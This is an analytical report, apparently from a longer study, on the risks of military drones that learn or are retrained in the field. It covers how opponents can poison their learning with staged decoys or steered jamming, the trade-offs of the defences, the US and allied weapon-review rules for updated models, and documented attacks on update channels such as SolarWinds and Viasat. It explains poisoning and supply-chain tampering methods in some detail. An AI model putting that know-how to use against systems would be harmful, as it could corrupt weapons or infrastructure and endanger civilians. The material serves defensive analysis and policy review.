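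Single-use drones are hardly exposed to manipulation of their learning, because whatever they learn is lost on impact. Drones that share what they learn, as in AdaptFly, are the most exposed, because one drone's flight past a scene staged by the opponent could affect others that never went near it.

### A radio that the jammer can steer

An opponent can influence what a radio learns in the field by deciding which of its bursts fail. Radios had looked like the safest place for online learning because the receiver correctly reports whether each burst got through.

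Suppose the jammer is covering A and the four-channel radio is using C, which delivers 90%. The jammer spoils one burst on C, and the radio moves to D, which delivers 60%. The radio's regular tests of the other channels then try C only once in thirty bursts. If the jammer switches from A to C for just those bursts, C's score never recovers.

The radio now delivers about 55% of its data, counting the bursts it spends on tests. A simple radio that stayed on C throughout would have lost only the one burst in thirty and delivered 87%. The learning radio does much worse under the same jamming because a brief event has a lasting effect on what it learns, and because anyone who has captured one knows when it runs its tests.

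The radio can counter this by choosing its test bursts and channels at random. The jammer can then no longer predict when the radio will try C, so it has to jam C nearly all the time, which makes leaving C the right decision. Random testing does not reduce the radio's performance on average, but it does not help against a jammer fast enough to detect each burst and respond before the burst ends.

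### A memory of real successes

In the robots that Singh and colleagues tested, the network is frozen and the system saves a new case in its memory only after a manoeuvre has worked. An opponent cannot shift the network but can arrange for a manoeuvre to succeed. Suppose a drone regularly enters a damaged building through the main door, and the opponent blocks the door but leaves a side window open. The drone gets in through the window and stores that path. On its next visit it starts from the stored path, and the opponent has had time to set a trap at the window. A count of wrongly saved cases would not include this one, because the manoeuvre worked.

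Because the system learns from a single example, an opponent can poison it by staging one event in hundreds of flights. Poisoned images that distort a batch's average stop having that effect when the batch ends, but a stored example remains until the system drops it or an engineer finds and deletes it.

### Going wrong without an opponent

A learning system can get worse without anyone trying to mislead it. Su and colleagues ran Tent through a long sequence of degraded photographs from CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Without any attack, Tent misclassified 60% of them, compared with 46% for the frozen model, probably because a model choosing among 100 classes guesses wrongly more often and Tent then strengthens the wrong guesses. More careful methods kept the error rate near 30%, so this decline is avoidable, at least on photographs.

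In their position paper *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list *drift*, a decline in performance after deployment, among the risks that set AI weapons apart from older automatic ones. They warn that operators may be unable to detect drift in systems that advise commanders. They propose extra oversight for any weapon whose AI can drift and contributes to decisions about lethal force.

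Systems that learn from their own output are especially prone to drift. In the US Navy design by Goodman and colleagues, the system adds images it has labelled with confidence to its classifiers' training data. If one of those labels is wrong, training on it makes the same kind of mistake more likely.

A drone's choice of where to look can also mislead it. If it flies only over tree lines where it has found vehicles before, it collects no evidence about other tree lines and can't find out whether its model of where vehicles hide is wrong about them. Occasional flights to unpromising places would correct this, as test bursts do for the radio, but each one takes a drone away from a place where it would probably find a vehicle.

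Drones that learn separately also become less alike. Suppose each flight shifts a drone's parameters by a small distance s in an independent random direction. After n flights, the typical distance between two drones' parameters is s × √(2n), which is 20s after 200 flights. A crew that borrows a drone from another unit then gets one that behaves in unfamiliar ways.

Testers have a similar problem. If 100 drones have diverged, 300 flights without a failure average only three per drone. Three such flights alone put the 95% upper confidence limit on a drone's failure rate at 63%. The drones' common origin makes the real uncertainty smaller, but it is hard to calculate by how much.

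One advantage of divergence is that an opponent who captures one drone learns less about the others. But drones that start from the same parameters and adjust a few of them would differ much less than the separately trained models that Nasr and colleagues tested, so the protection would be weaker than in those tests.

### What the defences cost

One defence is to learn only from verified cases, as Singh and colleagues' system does by storing only successes close to skills it already has. This keeps out most bad lessons, but also anything really new, which they place outside the system's scope. Vision models usually can't verify an answer, so they use their own confidence instead. In Su and colleagues' tests, ignoring uncertain images cut the error rate under one attack from 74% to 36%, but only from 54% to 46% under another that used images the model classified with high confidence. Nguyen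 and Nguyen's poisoned images received higher confidence scores than ordinary ones, so a confidence filter would let them through.

One method limits how far a model's parameters can move by keeping a running average of them that takes in only 0.1% of each change. Combined with a confidence filter and a check that the model gives the same answer for altered copies of an image, it brought the error rate in Su and colleagues' tests back to about 20%, the level without an attack. On photographs, this protection seems to reduce accuracy very little.

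Slow averaging would delay adaptation in flight. If the average moves 0.1% of the way toward new values at each step, it needs 693 steps to absorb half of a lasting change. With one step per 200 frames, that takes 77 minutes, longer than many small drones can stay in the air. The recalculated averages inside the network can still respond to fog within seconds, which is presumably why accuracy held up in the tests. But the system would be slow to adapt to a new kind of netting, which rescaling cannot correct. Slow averaging also gives only partial protection against poisoned images. It cut the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%, but a simple change to the images brought it back to about 41%.

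The drone can run the learning model alongside a frozen copy and let the learner overrule the copy in, say, no more than 4% of cases. This limits both the harm and the improvement from learning to four percentage points. If new netting covers 30% of the opponent's tanks, the cap prevents most of the improvement that learning was meant to provide. Running two models also takes up to twice the computing power.

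Wu and colleagues tried a gentler version, in which the network mixes the averages from its original training with those of the current batch. With 60% of the weight on the original averages, and a model trained to resist attack, attacks using 20 poisoned images succeeded about 20% of the time instead of every time. Accuracy on degraded photographs barely fell, but it fell more when they gave the original averages more weight, because the model adapted less. They warn that an attacker with more images might still succeed.

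**Resetting after each mission.** If the howitzer score returns to 0.9 whenever the drone lands, the opponent has to leave its decoys in place and teach every drone again on every flight. But the drone also forgets what it learned about real changes. A reset on landing comes too late for attacks that work within one batch. Su and colleagues tested a continuous version that returns a random 1% of the parameters to their original values at each step. On its own, it cut the error rates under the two attacks from 74% to 51% and from 54% to 30%, but adding it to the other defences combined brought no further improvement.

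With all four defences, a drone could learn small, familiar changes slowly and keep them for one flight. Learning in flight was meant to be fast, but a vision model would lose most of that advantage. Developers who retrained the model overnight on the day's footage could handle larger changes and test the result before use. The radio keeps more of the advantage of learning in flight, because random testing protects it with almost no drawback and overnight retraining would come too late.

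### A trial with an opponent in it

The published experiments, mostly on photographs, measure either how much adaptation helps or how badly an attacker can harm it. Testers would need to measure both on the same drones to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk.

Testers could fly three groups of reconnaissance drones on a test range, all starting with the same vision model. The first group's model stays fixed, the second's learns in flight, and the third's is retrained overnight. The drones mark targets without attacking, and umpires know the position of every tank, decoy, ambulance and lorry. In the first week the vehicles get new netting, but nobody tries to mislead the drones. In the second week, a team playing the opponent tries to mislead them. The team receives nets, paint and wood, as well as the starting model and the learning rule, as if it had captured a drone. It can watch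 the drones fly but cannot see their output.

Let G be the learning group's gain over the frozen group in the first week, and L its loss against the frozen group in the second. If the opponent manages to mislead a share w of flights, learning pays on average when:

w < G / (G + L)

By Su and colleagues' figures, Tent gained about 23 points without an attack and lost about 18 when the attacker supplied a fifth of the images. At those rates, learning would help on average as long as the opponent misled fewer than 56% of flights. This wide margin suggests that laboratory attacks alone are not enough to rule out online learning.

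An average can hide serious failures here, as it can after an update, so the umpires should score each type of vehicle separately.

To detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of real targets found, the testers would need a little under 400 independent sightings in each group. Sightings by one learning drone are not independent, because what it learns from one affects the next, so the testers would need many drones more than many flights. The comparison with the retrained group matters most, because if learning in flight beats the frozen model but not the one retrained overnight, an army can get most of the benefit without letting its drones learn from the opponent unsupervised.

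## When a changed weapon must be reviewed again

If developers retrain a drone's model overnight, someone has to decide whether it is still the weapon that officials approved. The most detailed public rules on this are probably American, and they involve three kinds of review. Testers check that a changed weapon is still safe, lawyers check that its use would be legal, and senior officials decide whether the military may have certain autonomous weapons. Each review has its own trigger, so a change may require one but not the others.

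The main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

### Tests after every change

The testing rule covers both kinds of weapon and applies to "any further changes to the system" after initial operational testing, the realistic trials of a new weapon. Each change needs "appropriate" verification and testing to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. This amounts to regression testing, although the 2023 text does not use the term. Testers must use the department's best available methods, and automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

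They must also look for new *operating states*. A drone's states might be searching, waiting for the pilot, attacking and flying home. A *state transition matrix* lists which state can follow which. If the pilot has to confirm every target, the drone can go from searching to waiting, but never straight to attacking. An update that lets the drone skip the wait when its video link drops adds an entry to the matrix, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing may then order new trials of the whole system.

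Retraining a drone's vision model usually adds no states or transitions, but afterwards an ambulance might trigger the existing transition from searching to attacking. The test for new states therefore detects changes in a weapon's logic better than changes in what it recognises.

The directive also doesn't define "critical safety features". A command that aborts an attack is surely one. A retrained drone's ability to tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle matters at least as much, but a tester could argue that this is ordinary performance and pass a model that recognises fewer ambulances than before.

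Nothing in the directive discourages updating. Before a weapon with AI enters service, testers must confirm that its autonomy algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The directive sets no time limit for the tests that follow each reprogramming.

### When senior officials must approve again

Unless exempt, autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much from those of the approved weapon that it falls "outside the scope of what was previously approved".

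Whether an update needs a new review therefore depends largely on how officials worded the first approval. Approval for a drone "with vision model 7" does not cover model 8, but approval for a drone "with any model that passes these tests" could cover years of updates, which would come close to what Allen proposed at CSIS. The directive does not tell officials how broadly to word an approval.

Many weapons do not need this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, including an FPV drone whose pilot picks every target. So are weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and an operator can intervene. An interceptor drone guarding an airbase could in principle get an entirely new recognition system without another review by the three officials, although it would still need tests and a legal review.

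A Pentagon working group can advise whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when one of the services or agencies asks. The organisation that wants the update therefore makes the first judgement, much as car manufacturers decide first whether an update affects their approval. Commanders must also prevent troops from modifying an exempt weapon in ways that would end its exemption. A unit workshop would need senior approval before removing the pilot's confirmation from its drones.

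The two approval points, formal development and fielding, are hard to apply to software. For most weapons, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, but a model that developers retrain in a week never has one. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, and it is unclear whether this includes loading a new model onto drones that troops already have.

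There is also no deadline for the review. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review takes weeks or a year. The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior approval in cases of urgent military need, but the separate requirements to test changes and legally review modifications still apply.

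### The legal duty to review a weapon

The duty to review a weapon's legality is older than Directive 3000.09 and binds far more countries. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine, Russia and Britain are parties. The United States is not, but its directive also requires legal reviews and lists the "modification" of a weapon as one of the occasions for them.

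Article 36 does not define when a modified weapon becomes a new one. A 2006 guide to legal reviews by the International Committee of the Red Cross covers existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and weapons that it modifies after they have passed a review. The guide sets no threshold for the second group, so on a literal reading even a new frequency table would count. A lawyer could review the table in a sentence, because it does not affect whom the drone attacks. A retrained detector is harder to dismiss, because it makes different mistakes even though its function is the same, and those mistakes may be what made the lawyer hesitate in the first review.

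The guide does not bind governments. Article 36 sets no deadline for reviews and does not require states to publish them, so there is no public count of how often a software update has led to a new review.

Britain's defence ministry added rules for AI in 2024 with a directive, JSP 936, that calls for managing an AI system's safety, legal and ethical risks throughout its life. A continuing duty avoids the question of when a changed weapon counts as new, but someone must still judge whether each update needs a full reassessment or only a few tests.

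Ukraine has the same treaty duty as Britain but updates its drones much faster. Official approval can be slow, as the team with the mobile repair workshop found, but front-line units rewrite firmware without going through a ministry. Ukraine does not appear to have published a rule on when a retrained model needs a new legal review. This matters more for drones that, according to the defence ministry, enter an assigned area and find a target there without a pilot than for drones whose pilot confirms each target, because the pilot can apply the law to that attack.

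Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), a group of government experts has met since 2016, but disagreement over how to define such weapons has held it back. The convention's next review conference was due in November 2026. An agreed definition would help lawyers sort weapons into classes but would not by itself settle when an update turns an approved weapon into a different one.

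### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to test and verify their AI systems rigorously. It does not specify which of the directive's triggers should change, if any.

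The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would bar a supplier from sending a new vision model straight to the troops' drones, the way CrowdStrike sent its faulty file straight to customers' computers. But the memorandum does not define "materially". A contracting officer's approval of a new version would also not replace the three officials' approval of the weapon.

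The memorandum also ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, including methods for maintaining high-security systems in service. These could provide the pass marks that the directive lacks, though some may be classified.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed. Gallego (2026) doubted that the Pentagon had analysed the risks well enough to meet such a short deadline. He warned that weaker safeguards and disrupted reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops or on civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict American use of their bases or airspace. That would give an opponent a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the United States had fielded too quickly.

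This adds a political motive to the data poisoning that laboratory researchers have studied. An opponent who wanted the Americans expelled might need to cause only one well-publicised attack on the wrong vehicle, without making the drone worse in general. A model that developers retrained in a hurry, or that learned in the field, would give that opponent more chances to cause one. Gallego described this danger without citing a case in which it had happened, and he did not discuss retraining. One of his six questions, which he wanted answered by 26 June, was how the department balanced rapid adoption against the risk of this kind of manipulation.

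The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised directive appears to have become public by 2 December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. The plans that depend on the revision have not slowed. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 and that its approved mission includes making adaptation part of operations. Unless the revision is issued before then, the command's staff will be adapting weapons under rules that do not clearly cover a retrained model.

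### Shorter reviews for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon has already limited repeat reviews of weapons that bring down drones, in a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 and the department published on 2 October. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the official announcement (the Trump administration calls the department the Department of War). Under the memo, an armed service that has already reviewed a system's safety in a particular configuration and use may not repeat that review unless a "material change creates a new risk". Lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

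The first rule is unclear about software updates. If every software version is a new configuration, the ban on repeat reviews never applies to an update. If not, a reviewer has to decide whether the change is material and whether the risk is new. For example, if a retrained interceptor mistakes small civilian aircraft for drones twice as often as the old version did, the risk is larger but not new, and an official in a hurry could conclude that no review is due.

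ExecutiveGov reports that the memo also requires officials to use another service's approvals and test results when these cover the same component, configuration or use. This saves repeated work, but if the Air Force tested version 3 and the Army wants version 5, the results don't cover the version the Army will use. Officials will also grant interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, and they will not extensively review passive sensors and other non-weapon equipment.

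A new version may also need permission to connect to military networks. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the Pentagon wants to cut this step from months to days or weeks for systems that have passed their tests. If any authority fails to act on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office.

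Hegseth's corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, changed who handles a legal review but not the conditions for one. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, the correction removed references to a deputy general counsel for the office that manages unmanned systems, including a line under which the deputy would have helped coordinate reviews before fielding. Completed reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force.

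The corrected copy requires officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Although delay can be dangerous when drones are flying over a base, this requirement gives a reviewer who has doubts about a changed weapon a reason to approve it, because holding it back creates a record with the reviewer's name on it.

Even the 10-day limit is long for frequent updates. In the earlier example of a two-week cycle, retraining took five days, testing seven and loading two. If the lawyers need the test results before they can start, a 10-day review lengthens the cycle from 14 days to 24. They could start earlier, but would then be judging a model whose failure rate nobody had measured. It might be better for lawyers to review the test plan and pass marks once, and to look at a new version only when its results don't meet those marks.

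None of these deadlines applies to an ordinary attack drone. Many counter-drone weapons defend bases, so the directive already exempts them from senior approval. The main checks left for those weapons are the safety and legal reviews, and the memo shortens both.

### Noticing that something has changed

A change to a weapon can trigger a new review only if someone notices it. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to monitor weapons for changes in design or environment that call for more tests. The Pentagon's new software instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026), could make this monitoring easier. According to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026), it requires each part of the department to check an AI system's performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation, and requires people to approve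 AI-written changes to critical functions.

Developers must also record the significant datasets they used to generate or test software, along with the models and versions. For a vision model, a reviewer could see from this record that version 7 was trained on summer footage and version 8 on winter footage. Someone still has to decide how far a benchmark score may fall before it is a reason for review.

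Practice may fall short of the rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by government auditors of officials on 10 military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. If nobody monitors a weapon in use, a review that depends on noticing a decline will not start. The survey can't show how common the problem is, because some of the projects were at an early stage and the Pentagon has more than 300. The office that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

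### Four changes to one drone

Suppose an American attack drone has one mode in which a pilot confirms each target and another in which it searches an assigned area and attacks tanks and artillery on its own. The second mode makes it an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The three officials have approved it for open country, against an opponent that jams radio links and paints its tanks in camouflage colours. The force now wants to make four changes.

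| Change | New tests? | New legal review? | New senior approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frequency table | Yes, but brief | Only in form | Almost certainly not |
| Vehicle detector retrained for the same targets | Yes, to an unclear extent | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trucks added to the targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online learning switched on | Yes at first, then unclear | Yes, but of which version? | Yes for switching it on, unclear for what it learns |

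Changing the frequency table is the simplest case. Technicians would check that the link, including the abort command, works on the new band, because losing that command would degrade a safety feature. Officials already expected jamming, so jamming on another band is probably not a substantially different countermeasure. The slowest step may be getting permission to transmit on the new band, which is outside the weapon rules. In his memo, Hegseth treats spectrum approval as a barrier and asks for ways to speed it up, but only for counter-drone systems.

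Whether the retrained detector must be reviewed again depends on what counts as an algorithm. Retraining changed the network's parameters but not its design or code. A programmer might call the parameters data and conclude that the algorithm has not changed. But the parameters determine what the drone attacks, so a reviewer could just as reasonably treat new parameters as a new algorithm.

The directive requires developers to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, so sending every retrained version through two senior approvals would make little sense. The existing approval probably covers ordinary retraining unless the drone's behaviour changes substantially, but the directive gives no measure of a substantial change. In the earlier example, two models disagreed on 4% of 3,000 recorded approaches. Officials might differ on whether that is a minor change, especially if some of those 120 approaches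 involved ambulances.

Officials approved the drone against painted tanks, so if the opponent covers its tanks with nets, the nets may be a countermeasure outside the approval. In that case, the old model needs a new senior review as much as the retrained one does, and an opponent could trigger an American review by changing its camouflage. Reviewers can avoid this by approving the drone against a broad list of disguises that testers have tried.

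Adding trucks as targets is the clearest case for another review, because intended targets are on the directive's list and civilians drive trucks. A newer model of tank would probably not differ substantially from the tanks already approved. Adding trucks would not require senior approval for a drone that had only the first, semi-autonomous mode, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt whatever they attack.

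The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous use is uncertain. A crew may send a semi-autonomous weapon against a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not against a general class of target or even a particular model of tank. A drone should therefore remain semi-autonomous if the crew chooses six trucks in a convoy that the crew can see, but it becomes autonomous if told to attack any truck on the road. Just Security gives the example of a swarm launched against a tank formation that breaks up before the drones arrive, and finds it unclear whether they may hunt the tanks one by one. The problem would be worse with trucks, because a military truck that has left its convoy can look like any other truck.

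Switching on online learning changes the algorithm by any definition, so the switch itself should require tests, a legal review and senior approval. The directive does not make clear whether the "further changes" that need testing include those the drone then makes to itself. If they do, the drone would have to stop for tests each time it learned something, which would make it unusable. If they don't, its behaviour could come to differ greatly from what testers saw without anyone having to check it again. A drone with only the first mode could also learn to suggest targets differently without the three officials ever considering it.

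Two of the newer texts cover more than their drafters probably intended. The software instruction requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Its subject is code, but a model that adjusts its own target recognition in flight also makes such a change, and nobody approves it. The presidential memorandum requires that no adversary be able to materially modify a military AI system without the government's approval. The drafters were presumably thinking of suppliers and hackers, but an opponent who uses wooden howitzers to teach a drone to ignore real ones has also modified the system.

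Reviewers could try to approve everything the learning might produce. This is possible for the four-channel radio, because it can only end up on one of four channels, and testers can fly the drone on each before anyone signs. A vision model that adjusts its parameters can change into more versions than any range could test, so the three officials would be approving the learning rule and its limits without having seen the version of the weapon that makes the attack.

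## Attacks on update channels

Reviewers and testers examine the version of a weapon that its developer gives them. The *update channel* is everything an update passes through from the developer's build server to the device. An opponent who breaks into it can change the software after review and testing are finished, or stop the update from arriving.

### From the build server to the drone

Before a company sends a retrained vision model to thirty brigades, its *build server* combines the model and the programmers' source code into one finished file. An intruder on that server can add code to the file without changing the source code. A person who approves every source code change, as the Pentagon now requires for AI-written changes to critical functions, would see nothing wrong. Tampering with the vision model would be even harder to spot, because nobody can tell from reading millions of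 parameters that a model ignores one type of launcher.

The developer then signs the file. A *digital signature* is a value that the developer calculates from the file with a secret *signing key*, and a device can check it with a matching public key. If anyone alters the file after signing, the check fails. Someone who steals the signing key can sign their own files, and every device that trusts the key will accept them, although the thief still has to deliver them. An intruder on the build server doesn't need the key, because they can tamper with the file before the developer unknowingly signs it.

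A *distribution server* stores the signed file and sends it to drones or to the laptops that technicians use to load them. If the drones check signatures, an intruder on this server can't make them accept an altered file. But the intruder can shut the server down, hold back an urgent fix, or offer an old version that the developer once signed, which may bring back weaknesses that later versions fixed. The server's records may also show which version each unit has, and so which drones an existing countermeasure still defeats.

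Updates may reach a device by radio, phone network, cable or memory card. Jamming can block an over-the-air update, but sending a false one is harder. *Breaking the Beam* demonstrated this second attack on a satellite internet modem, which accepted false firmware updates that the researchers transmitted to its dish from the ground. The attack works only on dishes within the transmitter's range.

An attacker who has physical access to a device usually gains control of only that device, but a whole product line may share a flaw. On 27 August 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published *CVE-2026-78251*, a notice of a critical flaw in drones from DJI, the Chinese company that makes the Mavic. The affected models share a built-in password. Someone connected to one of these drones could use the password to fill its update storage, which might stop it from installing later updates,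 even after a factory reset. The notice does not report an attack.

### Why one compromise can reach every drone

A bad update reaches every drone that installs it, including drones in a warehouse far from the front. Jammers affect only the drones within their range, which for portable jammers is so short that an army needs thousands of them to protect a long front, and some drones will still find a gap.

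Losses from software attacks are also distributed differently from losses to jamming. If jamming independently stops each drone with a probability of 50%, a brigade that launches 100 drones loses about 50, and there is almost no chance that fewer than 30 get through. If instead an opponent disables the whole fleet through its software on one day in a hundred, the average loss is only one drone in 100, but no drone works on that day, and the opponent can choose the day.

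Ukraine's many incompatible drones limit how far a malicious update can spread, just as they make it hard to distribute a good one widely. Stored drones are also protected if technicians load software only when a drone leaves the factory, because a later tampered version does not reach them. With three months of stock and a new version every two weeks, a tampered version would be on about a sixth of the drones by the time the next one came out. An intruder who kept access to the build server would tamper with each new version too, and after three months would have reached the whole stock.

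### SolarWinds

The clearest recorded case of a malicious update involved network software, not weapons. Orion, a program made by the American company SolarWinds, monitors computer networks for large organisations, including US government agencies. In December 2020 it emerged that intruders had been adding a hidden entry point, later named Sunburst, to Orion's own updates.

According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders never modified the company's source code repository. They worked on the build server with a tool that investigators call Sunspot. Krebs on Security (2021) reports CrowdStrike's finding that Sunspot waited until the build process opened particular files, then replaced them before the server compiled them. SolarWinds signed the resulting software and sent it to customers through its normal update process. A technical analysis on Google Cloud's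 site shows that the software containing the backdoor carried SolarWinds' valid signature, and traces the tampered updates to the company's own download site.

The intruders were inside SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into an update that went to customers. The versions containing Sunburst came out between March and June 2020. By the time anyone outside knew, the intruders had had access for nearly two years, and customers had had the first of these versions for about nine months.

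SolarWinds says that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version but that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where Sunburst could not contact the intruders. The intruders pursued only a few of the rest. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) reports that investigators narrowed a worst case of 16,800 to fewer than 100 non-government targets. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* reports that nine federal agencies were also victims.

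GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), an official audit, names Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service as the SolarWinds intruder. Spies have good reason to use few of the entry points they create, because each use risks discovery. An army that wanted to ground a fleet of drones could use all of them at once, so the 18,000 entry points created are a better guide to how far a tampered update can spread than the 100 that were used.

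Recovery was slow because victims had to remove the bad version and also find out what the intruders had done. After five months, SolarWinds was only "close to completing" its investigation. A brigade in the same position would have to decide whether to fly its drones during those months.

The SolarWinds signature was genuine. It showed that the file came from SolarWinds and had not changed since the company signed it, but the intruders had made their change before the signing.

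### The servers behind Russia's "1001" firmware

Russian and Ukrainian troops both fly the DJI Mavic 3, a civilian drone with restrictions that hinder its use in combat. In the summer of 2023 a group of volunteers called Russian Hackers for the Front released firmware named "1001" that removes many of these restrictions. It stops the drone from broadcasting its identity to detectors and lets it fly without GPS. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, the group had reached version 53 two years later. If it numbered the versions in order, it released one about every two weeks.

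The group does not offer the firmware for download, to keep it from civilians and Ukrainians. Technicians at service centres install it from special laptops, called terminals, that apparently receive new versions from the group's servers. This keeps the firmware from spreading but makes hundreds of centres depend on the same servers.

In July 2025 attackers broke into those servers, put a false message on the terminals and switched the servers off. The group told its service centres to stop using the terminals until further notice. It reported having more than 400 centres by August 2024.

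The breach itself is credible because the developers announced it themselves, and The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* notes that Russian military developers rarely admit intrusions. Their claim that the attackers did not alter the firmware is less credible, since they had a strong interest in reassuring pilots. They first called the risk of tampering "extremely low", and later said they had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. That check could have missed earlier tampering if the attackers had had access for more than a week.

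The figures for the scale of the programme also come from its developers. They claimed 200,000 converted drones in March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May, which Shakirov works out as about 560 a day. Sam Bendett, an American analyst of Russian drones, has called an earlier total unverifiable. At the claimed rate, a week without terminals would have delayed about 3,900 drones, but most could still have been used later. Each centre converts only one or two drones a day, so technicians could probably have cleared the backlog quickly once service resumed. Drones that already had the firmware could keep flying.

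The developers do not appear to have announced when service resumed. The Record wrote later that month that the attack had disabled the systems "briefly". Russian bloggers have since claimed that more than 400,000 Mavics have been converted, according to Robotics Press' *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus*. That would mean conversions continued, but the claim is no easier to verify than the others.

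Nobody has claimed the attack. Shakirov thinks it reasonable to guess that a Ukrainian intelligence agency was responsible, but he calls this speculation. He also writes that the attackers did not compromise the update system. That is right in a narrow sense if the firmware stayed clean, and nobody has shown that any update was corrupted. But the servers were part of the update channel, and the attackers stopped them from delivering updates, so this was still an attack on the channel.

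A smaller attack in February 2024 had the same aim. COS Project, another Russian volunteer group, writes firmware for drone controllers and monitors, and Shakirov reports that its users temporarily could not update their controllers. Both HUR and the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking group, claimed responsibility. Kyiv Post reported a much larger claim by HUR, probably about the same operation, that Russian troops lost access to their drones and could not send video to command posts. Shakirov's account suggests that the servers failed under a flood of traffic, which would explain blocked updates but not drones that stopped working. HUR's claim of wider effects therefore needs independent evidence.

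### Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite internet modems across Europe began to fail. The modems connected to KA-SAT, a network owned by the American company Viasat. Several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine, where the government and army also used the network.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), an intruder entered through a misconfigured remote-access system and reached the part of the network that operators use to manage modems. The intruder then sent legitimate types of commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect.

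Viasat later said the attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* puts the network at 110,000 to 120,000 modems, so the attack disabled roughly a third to two-fifths of them. It also cut off remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, perhaps unintentionally.

Viasat, Western governments and independent researchers all confirm the attack. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022) attributes it to the Russian military, and the EU declaration in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022) to Russia. A Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the invasion, but nobody has published a measure of how much this hampered Ukrainian troops.

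Accounts differ on whether this was an attack on the update channel. Viasat wrote in March 2022 that it had no evidence that anyone had used its update process, and told The Hacker News (2022) that it did not consider the incident a supply-chain attack. The security company SentinelOne had proposed in *AcidRain* that the attackers used the management system in a supply-chain attack to send the modems a *wiper*, a program that destroys stored data.

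In August 2023 Viasat's head of information security, Mark Colaluca, gave a fuller account at a conference. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that the attackers reached a server that sent software updates to the modems and used it to deliver the wiper. This account probably deserves more weight than the company's first statement because it is later and draws on a longer investigation. But it is a reporter's paraphrase, and CyberScoop's report on the same talk mentions only a system for communicating with modems. The attackers probably misused a server in the update channel without tampering with an official update. Viasat found no sign that anyone had altered its firmware files.

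A modem or drone that obeys remote commands to change its own memory can fail just as completely as one that installs a false update. A drone fleet with well-protected updates could therefore still be exposed through the system that its managers use to configure it.

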